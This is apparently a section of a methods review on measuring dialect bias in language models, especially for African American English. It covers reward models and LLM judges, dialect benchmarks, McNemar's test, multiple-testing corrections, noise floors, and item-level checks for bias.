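In August 2026, Yang found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the correct answer to a ReDial problem twice, after the standard English version and after the AAE version. The average difference was statistically significant for eight of the ten models, but its direction depended on the task. On average, scores were 0.43 higher after standard English in programming, but higher after AAE by 0.08 in logic and 0.14 in planning. In mathematics there was no significant difference. The largest of these differences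 was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The direction also changed with training. One reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B gave scores 0.41 higher after standard English, while its counterpart built on the instruction-tuned version gave scores 0.19 higher after AAE.

Both findings can be true, because Yang varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. Suppose that a reward model gives these scores:

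| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the standard question | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| After the AAE question | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The correct answer scores 0.3 higher after the AAE question than after the standard one, so Yang's measure would show a preference for AAE. But the reward model ranks the two answers correctly only after the standard question, so its accuracy is lower for AAE. Because common training methods compare several answers to the same question, the ranking matters more than the 0.3 difference, and Mire and colleagues' results are more relevant to predicting what a model will learn.

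Yang also had the reward models score single words and word pieces as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate". This is weak evidence that dialect itself raises scores, since the words also differ in meaning and "Calculate" is an odd answer in any dialect.

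### Scoring texts one at a time or side by side

A judge can score each text separately or see two texts together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tried both on 2,019 AAE tweets and the standard English versions that crowdworkers had written of them. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. The researchers expressed the difference between the two versions as an effect size:

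d = (average difference in rating) / (standard deviation of the differences).

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Even when the models scored each version separately, they rated the standard versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. For articulation, the effect size (d) was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. When the models scored the two versions side by side, the differences generally grew. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by an average of 52%, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 went from 8 to 11 of the 12. The average absolute difference between the two ratings also generally increased, which matters because an effect size can rise just because the differences become more uniform.

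In other versions of Llama, side-by-side scoring did not consistently increase the bias unless the prompt named the two dialects. The crowdworkers' versions may also be more formal than the tweets, in which case some of the difference in "sophistication" would come from register.

Directly comparing two tweets with the same meaning increases the difference, perhaps because the judge has little besides form to compare. Dialect might have less influence in real comparisons, such as those between job applicants, because the texts also differ in content.

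The scoring method should match how people will use the judge. Someone auditing a tool that ranks applicants needs paired scoring, because separate scores could make the tool look fairer than it is. Someone estimating how well a chatbot serves AAE speakers can score each reply separately, since a user sees only one. However, Kondapally and colleagues found that even where Llama gave two tweets similar ratings, the probabilities it assigned to the possible ratings differed by dialect. A system that ranks people by such probabilities could still treat them differently based on dialect.

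Paired scoring is especially unreliable when one chatbot replies in AAE and another in standard English, because any dialect bias in the judge then affects which chatbot wins. Researchers can check for this bias by giving the judge pairs of replies that differ only in dialect and asking which is more accurate. An unbiased judge would rate nearly all the pairs as ties.

Correcting a judge for one method does not necessarily correct it for the other. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had given the standard one. This reduced the effect for six of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but for only four when it rated them side by side.

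### Judging how dialectal a reply is

In some tests the model must reply in a dialect, and the judge rates how well the reply fits it. Counting dialect features can mislead, because more features do not always make a text more convincing. Han's Korean benchmark showed that a word list can inflate such a score when the training text uses the same list.

Painter and colleagues found a related problem when they trained three small open models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Two of their three final training methods used a reward that gave 80% of its weight to dialect features and the rest to keeping the meaning. For each feature i, a classifier estimated the probability pᵢ that the text contained it, and

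dialect reward = log(1 + Σ pᵢ).

Ten features with a probability of 0.5 each add as much to the reward as five that are certainly present, so a model could raise its reward with text that only vaguely resembles many features. GRPO raised the feature score the most but did not produce the most convincing dialect. When human annotators picked the most dialectal of three replies, they chose the DPO reply for half of the Indian and Northern British items. DPO is a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The language model Phi-4 rated GRPO's replies the least dialectal for all three varieties. In a separate count, GRPO's output also had the fewest dialect markers for two of the three model families.

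Painter and colleagues also compared Phi-4 with the human annotators, using replies from versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each preferred the output of the model trained for the specific variety, in percent and leaving out ties:

| Compared with | Variety | People | Phi-4 | Phi-4 with a list of features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary instruction training | Australian | 48 | 43 | 81 |
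| | Indian | 84 | 71 | 96 |
| | Northern British | 87 | 32 | 60 |
| Reward for dialect features in general | Australian | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| | Indian | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| | Northern British | 85 | 100 | 100 |

A researcher relying on Phi-4 alone would have concluded that training on Northern British English made the output *less* Northern British than ordinary training did. With the list of features, Phi-4 agreed more closely with the human annotators on that comparison, but less closely on the Australian one. The human results are only a rough reference, because two people per variety judged 25 items for each comparison, and the two Australian annotators agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

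*DialectLLM*, the 2026 benchmark of nine national varieties, tried Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge of spelling, vocabulary and grammar in generated dialect. The paper concluded that the judge lacked the necessary knowledge and used its scores only as a rough guide. It also found that the judge tended to answer "not applicable" when small models produced repetitive nonsense, or Tagalog instead of Philippine English. The average left out those answers, so the worst replies did not count against the model.

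### Understanding, identifying and producing

DialectLLM uses multiple-choice questions instead of grading free text. In one task, a model names the variety used in a conversation. In the other, it picks which of several assistant replies fits the user's variety. None of the 17 models reached an average of 70% on either task, although the newest date from 2025.

A low score on these tasks is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a short conversation can fit several varieties. A model that always answered "British" would be right for 37% of one-turn conversations and 26% of eight-turn ones. On the version with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored below this baseline.

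Picking replies and naming varieties are skills that do not reliably improve together. Training Qwen3 8B to pick replies raised its accuracy in naming the variety of one-turn conversations by 8 to 17 points, but training it to name varieties lowered its accuracy in picking replies by an average of 10.6 points. Training on the tested task itself raised accuracy from about 30% to about 90% in one-turn conversations. However, the same converter produced the training and test conversations, so some of that gain may be specific to the converter's output.

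Picking a suitable reply is still easier than writing one. De Timmerman and colleagues tested writing by having three model configurations continue the 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. The instructions did not mention dialect. Each configuration saw five turns of conversation and a one-line summary of what the next speaker says, and wrote that turn 50 times. An older AAE classifier then looked for the five grammatical features:

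| Writer of the next turn | Turns with at least one AAE feature | F1 for detecting the features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actual speakers | 14% | |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.5% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 7.1% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.91 |

A model that can identify a dialect clearly won't necessarily use it, but the size of the shortfall is less certain. The 14% comes from only 100 human turns, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 22%. The summaries were also in standard English ("the speaker mentions they don't know how..."), which may have pulled the models toward standard wording. The models' AAE was also concentrated in a few excerpts, where as many as 49 of the 50 attempts contained an AAE feature. A model can therefore come close to the human average while using too much dialect in some conversations and none in most others.

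De Timmerman and colleagues also had a linguist choose the more natural of two continuations. GPT-4.1 mini won at least 72% of its comparisons with each Gemini configuration, counting ties as half a win. But the longer continuation won 72% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the longest continuations. The linguist was not an AAE speaker, so this result is weak evidence of whether AAE speakers would find the continuations natural.

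These results are a good reason to score understanding, identification and production separately. A chatbot could give the sister excellent interview questions without being able to name the dialect of the request. It could also label the request as AAE but misunderstand "She BEEN married", or use habitual *be* in its reply where no speaker would. Averaging the three scores would hide which ability was weak, and could lower a chatbot's score for not producing a dialect that the user never wanted it to use.

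### Whether a model should answer in the user's dialect

How to score production depends on what users want, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, though not everyone will want one. The case is strongest when a model continues or edits a person's own writing, because switching to standard English replaces the writer's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six open models it tested favoured standard continuations of AAE tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The paper cites user studies in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE.

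De Timmerman and colleagues go further, arguing that a model should adapt without being asked, because otherwise the people these systems already serve worst have to do extra work. But this conflicts with users' wish to choose, unless the model can tell from the conversation what they prefer.

Imitating a user's dialect can also make a model's replies worse. Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2024), cited by De Timmerman and colleagues, found that telling a model to match a user's variety increased stereotyping and reduced comprehension. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users felt alienated by AI writing tools when the tools failed to recognise AAE and when they tried to imitate it. They report that in *Finding A Voice* (2025), AAE-speaking evaluators rated text chatbots lower as the density of AAE features rose. Those chatbots wrote each reply and then converted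 it into AAE, so the evaluators may have disliked the conversion more than the use of AAE.

DialectLLM provides evidence for using dialect features sparingly in national varieties, though not in AAE. It asked linguists and native speakers which grammatical features a model should use in its own replies. For some varieties, they rejected up to 90% of the features listed in eWAVE, the grammar atlas. Other native speakers then compared replies that used only the approved features with replies that used all the features speakers might use. They preferred the replies limited to approved features in 81% of pairs and the others in 4%. A judge that rewarded the number of dialect features would have got most of these pairs wrong.

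The result is weaker than it looks. The published instructions for the Nigerian annotators said that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner" and gave "ain't" as an example of something a model should understand. Instructions like these discourage people from approving nonstandard grammar. Both kinds of reply also contained some dialect, so the comparison does not show whether speakers would have preferred plain standard English.

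Scoring should depend on the task. When a model edits a user's African American English (AAE), changing the dialect without being asked should count as an error. When a user asks for a reply in AAE, speakers of the dialect should judge whether it sounds right, and a count of dialect features can't replace their judgment. When a user just asks a question in AAE, the score should mainly reflect whether the answer is correct and useful, and a reply in standard English should not lose points unless the user has asked for something else.

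## Calculating and reporting a dialect gap

Subtracting a model's score on the dialect version of a test from its score on the standard-language version does not show how many answers changed, or whether an ordinary rewording would have changed as many.

When Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert BoolQ's yes/no questions into African American English (AAE), Gemma 2B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 67.7%, a gap of 3.6 points. The paper also gives a much larger loss, measured only on the questions that Gemma had answered correctly in standard English. It answered 85.9% of these correctly in AAE, a loss of 14.1 points.

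### Answers lost and gained

The two results fit together once the answers that changed from wrong to right are counted too:

lost = 71.3% × (100% − 85.9%) = 10.1% of all questions

gained = 67.7% − 71.3% × 85.9% = 6.5% of all questions

The difference is the net fall of 3.6 points.

These percentages come from slightly different sets of questions. The 71.3% covers 9,348 questions, while the other two figures cover only questions that the conversion changed, of which there were 9,077. The paper's appendix shows that Gemma got 6,477 of those 9,077 right in standard English, which is enough to reconstruct the counts to within a few questions:

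| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right in standard English | 5,564 | 913 | 6,477 |
| Wrong in standard English | 581 | 2,019 | 2,600 |
| Total | 6,145 | 2,932 | 9,077 |

On the same questions, Gemma lost 913 correct answers and gained 581, a net loss of 332, or 3.7 points. The choice of questions barely matters here, but it can reverse the sign of a result. For Chicano English, the paper lists a gain of 0.7 points for Gemma on BoolQ. The conversion had changed only 3,656 questions, and on those Gemma scored 72.9% in standard English and 72.0% in Chicano English, a loss of 0.9 points.

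The method behind the 14.1-point figure can't show a gain, because it counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. Any rewording that makes some of those answers wrong will therefore show a loss, even if it improves the overall score. The same thing happens in reverse. Of the 6,145 questions that Gemma answered correctly in AAE, it had missed 581 in standard English, so switching from AAE to standard English would seem to lower accuracy by 9.5 points.

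On MMLU, Gemma wrongly answered about 594 questions in AAE that it had first answered correctly, and correctly answered about 610 that it had first answered wrongly. Its overall score therefore rose by 0.1 points, even though its accuracy on the questions it had first answered correctly fell by 15.6 points.

Pan and colleagues focus on these questions because they show where a model can answer in standard English but not in a dialect. This assumes that every right answer reflects knowledge, but Gemma's MMLU score was only 9 points above chance. If each answer came from either knowledge or a blind guess, nearly two thirds of Gemma's right answers were guesses, and a rewording could easily change those.

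### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether chance could explain the difference between losses and gains. It ignores the items on which the two versions agree. If losses and gains were equally likely, each changed answer would be like a coin toss, and Gemma's 1,494 changes should have split into about 747 of each. With b for losses and c for gains, the version of the test in *LLMAdBench* (2026) is

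χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (332 − 1)² / 1,494 = 73.3.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so 73.3 is very strong evidence that losses outnumbered gains. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2.8 to 4.5 points.

When few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, where only the first method is right on eight and only the second is right on one. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least that unevenly is 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 3.9%. The exact and approximate tests can disagree near the significance threshold. In a comparison of two models on HellaSwag, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one. The p-value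 is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Only the approximate result is significant at the usual 5% level.

A significant result does not show that the dialect caused the loss, because random changes to a model's answers also lower a score that is well above chance. Suppose a rewording reverses 10% of a model's yes/no answers, regardless of whether they were right. A model that scored 71.4% would lose 7.14 points and gain 2.86, a net fall of about 4.3 points. On a test as large as BoolQ, that fall would be highly significant even if the rewording had nothing to do with dialect.

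Another problem is that running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. Lin and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model and prompt on ReDial, their set of paired standard and AAE reasoning problems. If dialect made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 72% (1 − 0.95²⁵). They used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 25 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/25, the next below 0.05/24, and so on. The first p-value to miss its threshold and all those ranked after it count as not significant.

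The correction could matter for some of the grammar rules that Pan and colleagues tested. They list 19 with significant losses, and the largest p-value is 0.029, for "ain't" as a negated form of "to be". They also tested at least one rule that is not on the list, dropping "the". With 20 or more tests, Holm's threshold for the 19th-smallest p-value is at most 0.025, so if the listed p-values are uncorrected, the loss for "ain't" would not be significant after correction. Some of the other losses are significant but tiny. Dropping auxiliaries in questions with words like "what" lowered accuracy by 0.27 points, which reached significance only because the rule applied to 10,926 questions.

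### How much ordinary rewording changes

To find out how much of a gap comes from dialect, researchers need to measure the noise floor, which is how much scores or answers change when the items are reworded in the same variety. Pan and colleagues did not measure one, but suppose that a standard English paraphrase of the same 9,077 questions had made Gemma lose 700 correct answers and gain 560. Its score would have fallen by 1.5 points, so only the other 2.1 of the 3.7 points would exceed the loss from ordinary rewording. Researchers could then use McNemar's test to compare the paraphrase directly with the AAE version.

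Studies of standard English suggest that the noise floor can be high. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing ARC's science questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by 6 to 10 points, more than Gemma lost on BoolQ in AAE. Some of that loss may have occurred because the language models that wrote the paraphrases changed the meaning of some questions, which can also happen in a dialect test.

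The score can also stay the same while many answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about medical images. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. Gemma changed 16.5% of its BoolQ answers in AAE, within that range. A high number of changed answers is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble with dialect, although the models and tasks differ too much to use this range as an estimate of Gemma's noise floor.

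The most detailed study of a noise floor is *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026), which concerns bias scores across languages. Kumar tested ten open models on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages. Each item offers a continuation that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and the score is above 0.5 if the model finds the stereotyped one more likely. Kumar reworded the English items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and also had a language model reword 100 of them.

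The average English score was 0.536. Rewording the English text typically moved a model's average by 0.008, which is the noise floor. Average scores were 0.007 lower in Spanish and 0.030 lower in Hindi. A shift as small as the Spanish one could easily occur without any change of language. All 70 combinations of model and language showed a drop, but only 28 drops remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English was significant.

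Individual choices changed much more than the averages. Models made the same choice on 65–74% of the reworded English items and on 54–63% of the translated ones. So 26–35% of their choices changed even when the items stayed in English.

Several details of the method would carry over to dialect tests:

- **The strength of the rewording.** German round trips left 28% of the text fields unchanged and gave a noise floor of 0.002, compared with 0.010 for Japanese. If a dialect version changes nearly every question, the control should change about as much.
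- **More than one rewording.** A single paraphrase may happen to be unusually easy or hard. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five for each question, which would give a range.
- **Models that share the same items.** All ten of Kumar's models read the same translations, so ten drops were not ten independent pieces of evidence. When Kumar averaged over the models first and treated the items as the sample, only Hindi, Swahili and Korean fell clearly further than reworded English. The same caution applies to Yang's rerun of ReDial, where all eight models did worse in AAE but read the same rewrites.
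- **A planted effect.** Kumar added shifts of known size to the reworded English results to see whether the test would find them. It found a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but one of 0.02 in only 19%. Kumar also put two labelling mistakes back into the scoring program, and every significant drop disappeared. A finding of no gap is therefore more convincing if the same program can detect a gap that the researchers put there.

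Kumar estimates that finding a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items per language. For right and wrong answers, a similar calculation gives

items needed ≈ 7.84 × (share of answers that change correctness) / (gap)².

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. If 16.5% of answers change, as they did for Gemma, detecting a 3.7-point gap takes about 950 items, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 13,000. ReDial's 1,216 items could detect a gap of about 3.3 points. The test needs fewer items if the model changes fewer answers.

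### When one task supplies most of the gap

An overall score can make a problem with one task look like a general weakness. GPT-4o scored 0.116 lower on ReDial's AAE versions than on the standard ones. On the planning task, which contains 240 of the 1,216 items (19.7%), its score fell from 0.783 to 0.312. This task alone contributed

0.197 × (0.783 − 0.312) = 0.093

to the total gap, or 80% of it.

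Converting the scores for all seven source tests into numbers of items gives these net losses, where a negative number means a gain:

| Source test | Items | Net loss, plain prompt | Net loss, step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 10 | 6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 150 | −1 | −3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 162 | 11 | 2 |
| LogicBench (logic) | 200 | 7 | 14 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 150 | −2 | 5 |
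| SVAMP (mathematics) | 150 | 3 | 4 |
| AsyncHow (planning) | 240 | 113 | 24 |
| All | 1,216 | 141 | 52 |

Outside the planning task, GPT-4o lost a net 28 of 976 items, or 2.9 points, with either prompt, so the smaller overall gap with step-by-step reasoning came entirely from planning. GPT-4o may have worked through the standard planning problems without being told to, but answered the AAE ones straight away. If so, its replies to the standard problems should be longer than its replies to the AAE ones when it isn't told to reason step by step.

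The overall gap also depends on how the researchers weight the tests. It is 11.6 points if every item counts equally, 9.1 if each of the seven source tests counts equally, and 13.8 if each of the four tasks counts equally. None of these weightings is correct for users in general, because the mix of tasks in ReDial depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose.

### Scores near the ceiling

When a model gets nearly everything right in standard English, even a substantial relative increase in errors lowers its accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SciQ's science questions fell from 97.7% to 97.0% when Pan and colleagues converted them into AAE. That is a loss of only 0.7 points, but the error rate rose by about 30%, from 2.3% to 3.0%. On the MMLU questions that the conversion changed, the same model lost more accuracy, 1.9 points, but its error rate rose by only about 7%, from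 28.9% to 30.8%.

MMLU therefore has the larger gap in points, and SciQ has the larger relative increase in errors. The gap in points shows how many more users would get a wrong answer, while the relative increase shows how much less reliable the model is. The relative increase can look dramatic when errors are rare, because a rise from one error in 1,000 to two is an increase of 100%. Giving both scores lets readers calculate either figure.

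Low scores restrict the gap as well, as they did for Llama 3.1 70B on the planning tasks in Yang's rerun of ReDial.

### Finding items that behave differently

The subtraction also assumes that the two versions measure the same ability. Researchers who design tests for people call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal definition from the psychologist William Meredith:

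F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X is a person's response to the test, ξ is the ability the test should measure, and g is the person's group. The equation means that once we know a person's ability, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their response. In a dialect test, the models take the place of the people, and the two versions of the test take the place of the groups.

Differential item functioning is a failure of this condition in a particular item. According to *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024), it occurs when an item is easier or harder, relative to the other items, for people of the same ability. If a few items became almost impossible in a dialect while most stayed the same, those few would stand out, but no item would stand out if they all became harder by the same amount, even though the models would do worse.

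One way to find such items is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes for tests of people. Applied to a dialect test, it would group models by their total score on each version and compare only those with similar totals. Suppose that the results for one item are:

| Total score | Standard, right | Standard, wrong | Dialect, right | Dialect, wrong |
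| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40–60% | 12 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 60–80% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

For each row k, let A and B be the right and wrong answers in standard English, C and D those in the dialect, and N the total. The pooled odds ratio is

α = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ) = (4.8 + 4.8) / (1.8 + 1.8) = 2.7.

The odds of a right answer to this item are 2.7 times as high in standard English as in dialect, even for models with the same total score. If the item were equally hard for these models in both versions, the odds ratio would be about 1. A researcher would flag the item if the difference were too large to be due to chance.

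Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used a different method on two translated benchmarks. They estimated the difficulty of each item in each language with the formula

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. They then used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, to put the difficulty scales of English and each other language on the same footing. Suppose that the anchors are 0.5 harder in Swahili on average, and another item is 1.5 harder. Its corrected shift is 1.0, enough to lower a model's chance of answering it from 50% to 27%. They flagged an item if its shift was significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%.

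On average, 48.3% of the tested items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in Global MMLU were flagged as noticeably easier or harder than their English versions, even after accounting for a language's overall difficulty. The share for individual languages ranged from 34% to 63% on MGSM and from 21% to 69% on Global MMLU. Swahili had the highest share on both, tied with Telugu on MGSM.

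These results concern languages, and dialects of one language should usually differ less than separate languages do. The study used about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Many are probably versions of the same few base models, which would make chance differences look more significant than they are.

Nobody seems to have published the same item-by-item analysis for a dialect test of language models. The closest examples test children. For *Performance of a Receptive Language Test among Young Children in Madagascar* (2015), Weber, Fernald and colleagues translated an American vocabulary test into official Malagasy, which follows the dialect of the capital, and gave it to 1,372 children across the country. They found problems with 57 of the 96 items, including both items with erratic answers and items that were unfair to speakers of some dialects. They also point out that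 items favouring different groups can cancel out in the total, so equal average scores do not prove that a test is fair. *Dialect and Mathematics Performance in African American Children Who Use AAE*, by Rhodes, Washington and Leon Guerrero, used a related method to study how second and third graders performed on arithmetic tasks.

For language models, Pan and colleagues come nearest with a regression on 535,239 answers that estimates how 12 categories of grammar rules affect accuracy. Eleven of them significantly lowered it. But they also estimate that answering the standard version correctly multiplies the odds of a right answer in dialect by only 1.35. In the BoolQ counts for Gemma above, those odds are 5,564 to 913 when the standard version was answered correctly and 581 to 2,019 when it wasn't, a factor of about 21. The regression may have matched the two versions incorrectly, so its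 other estimates are doubtful too.

An item-by-item analysis of ReDial would need many more models than the 13 in the original study. It would probably flag the apple pie problem, whose AAE version seems to contradict itself. Someone who knows the dialect would then have to read each flagged item to tell whether it is faulty or contains a dialect feature that is hard for models. The analysis would also miss a fault shared by all items, such as confusing answer instructions, because the anchors would become harder too.

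### What to report

Most of the figures needed to judge a dialect gap are easy to collect during a test. This is what they look like for Gemma 2B in AAE:

| Figure | Gemma 2B |
| --- | --- |
| Both scores on the same items | 71.4% and 67.7% on 9,077 BoolQ questions |
| Answers lost and gained | About 913 and 581 |
| Noise floor | Not measured |
| Change by task | BoolQ −3.7 points, SciQ −1.0, MMLU +0.1 |
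| Change by dialect feature | Existential *it* −3.1 points, *y'all* −1.3, missing "to be" before a noun phrase −1.0 (general results, not for Gemma alone) |
| How the researchers made the dialect text | Multi-VALUE's rules, applied to the questions but not to the answers or passages |
| Who checked it | Dialect speakers checked samples of the converter's output for an earlier study, but not these questions |

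*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how the order of answer options affects models, already reports losses and gains separately. It also states that it counts answers the scoring program could not read as wrong. A dialect test should report the number of unreadable answers in each version, so readers can tell format problems from wrong answers.

If researchers also publish the model's answers to both versions of every item, others can recalculate the gap with different weights, run McNemar's test and look for faulty items. They can't estimate the noise floor from these answers, because that requires running the model on reworded standard items.
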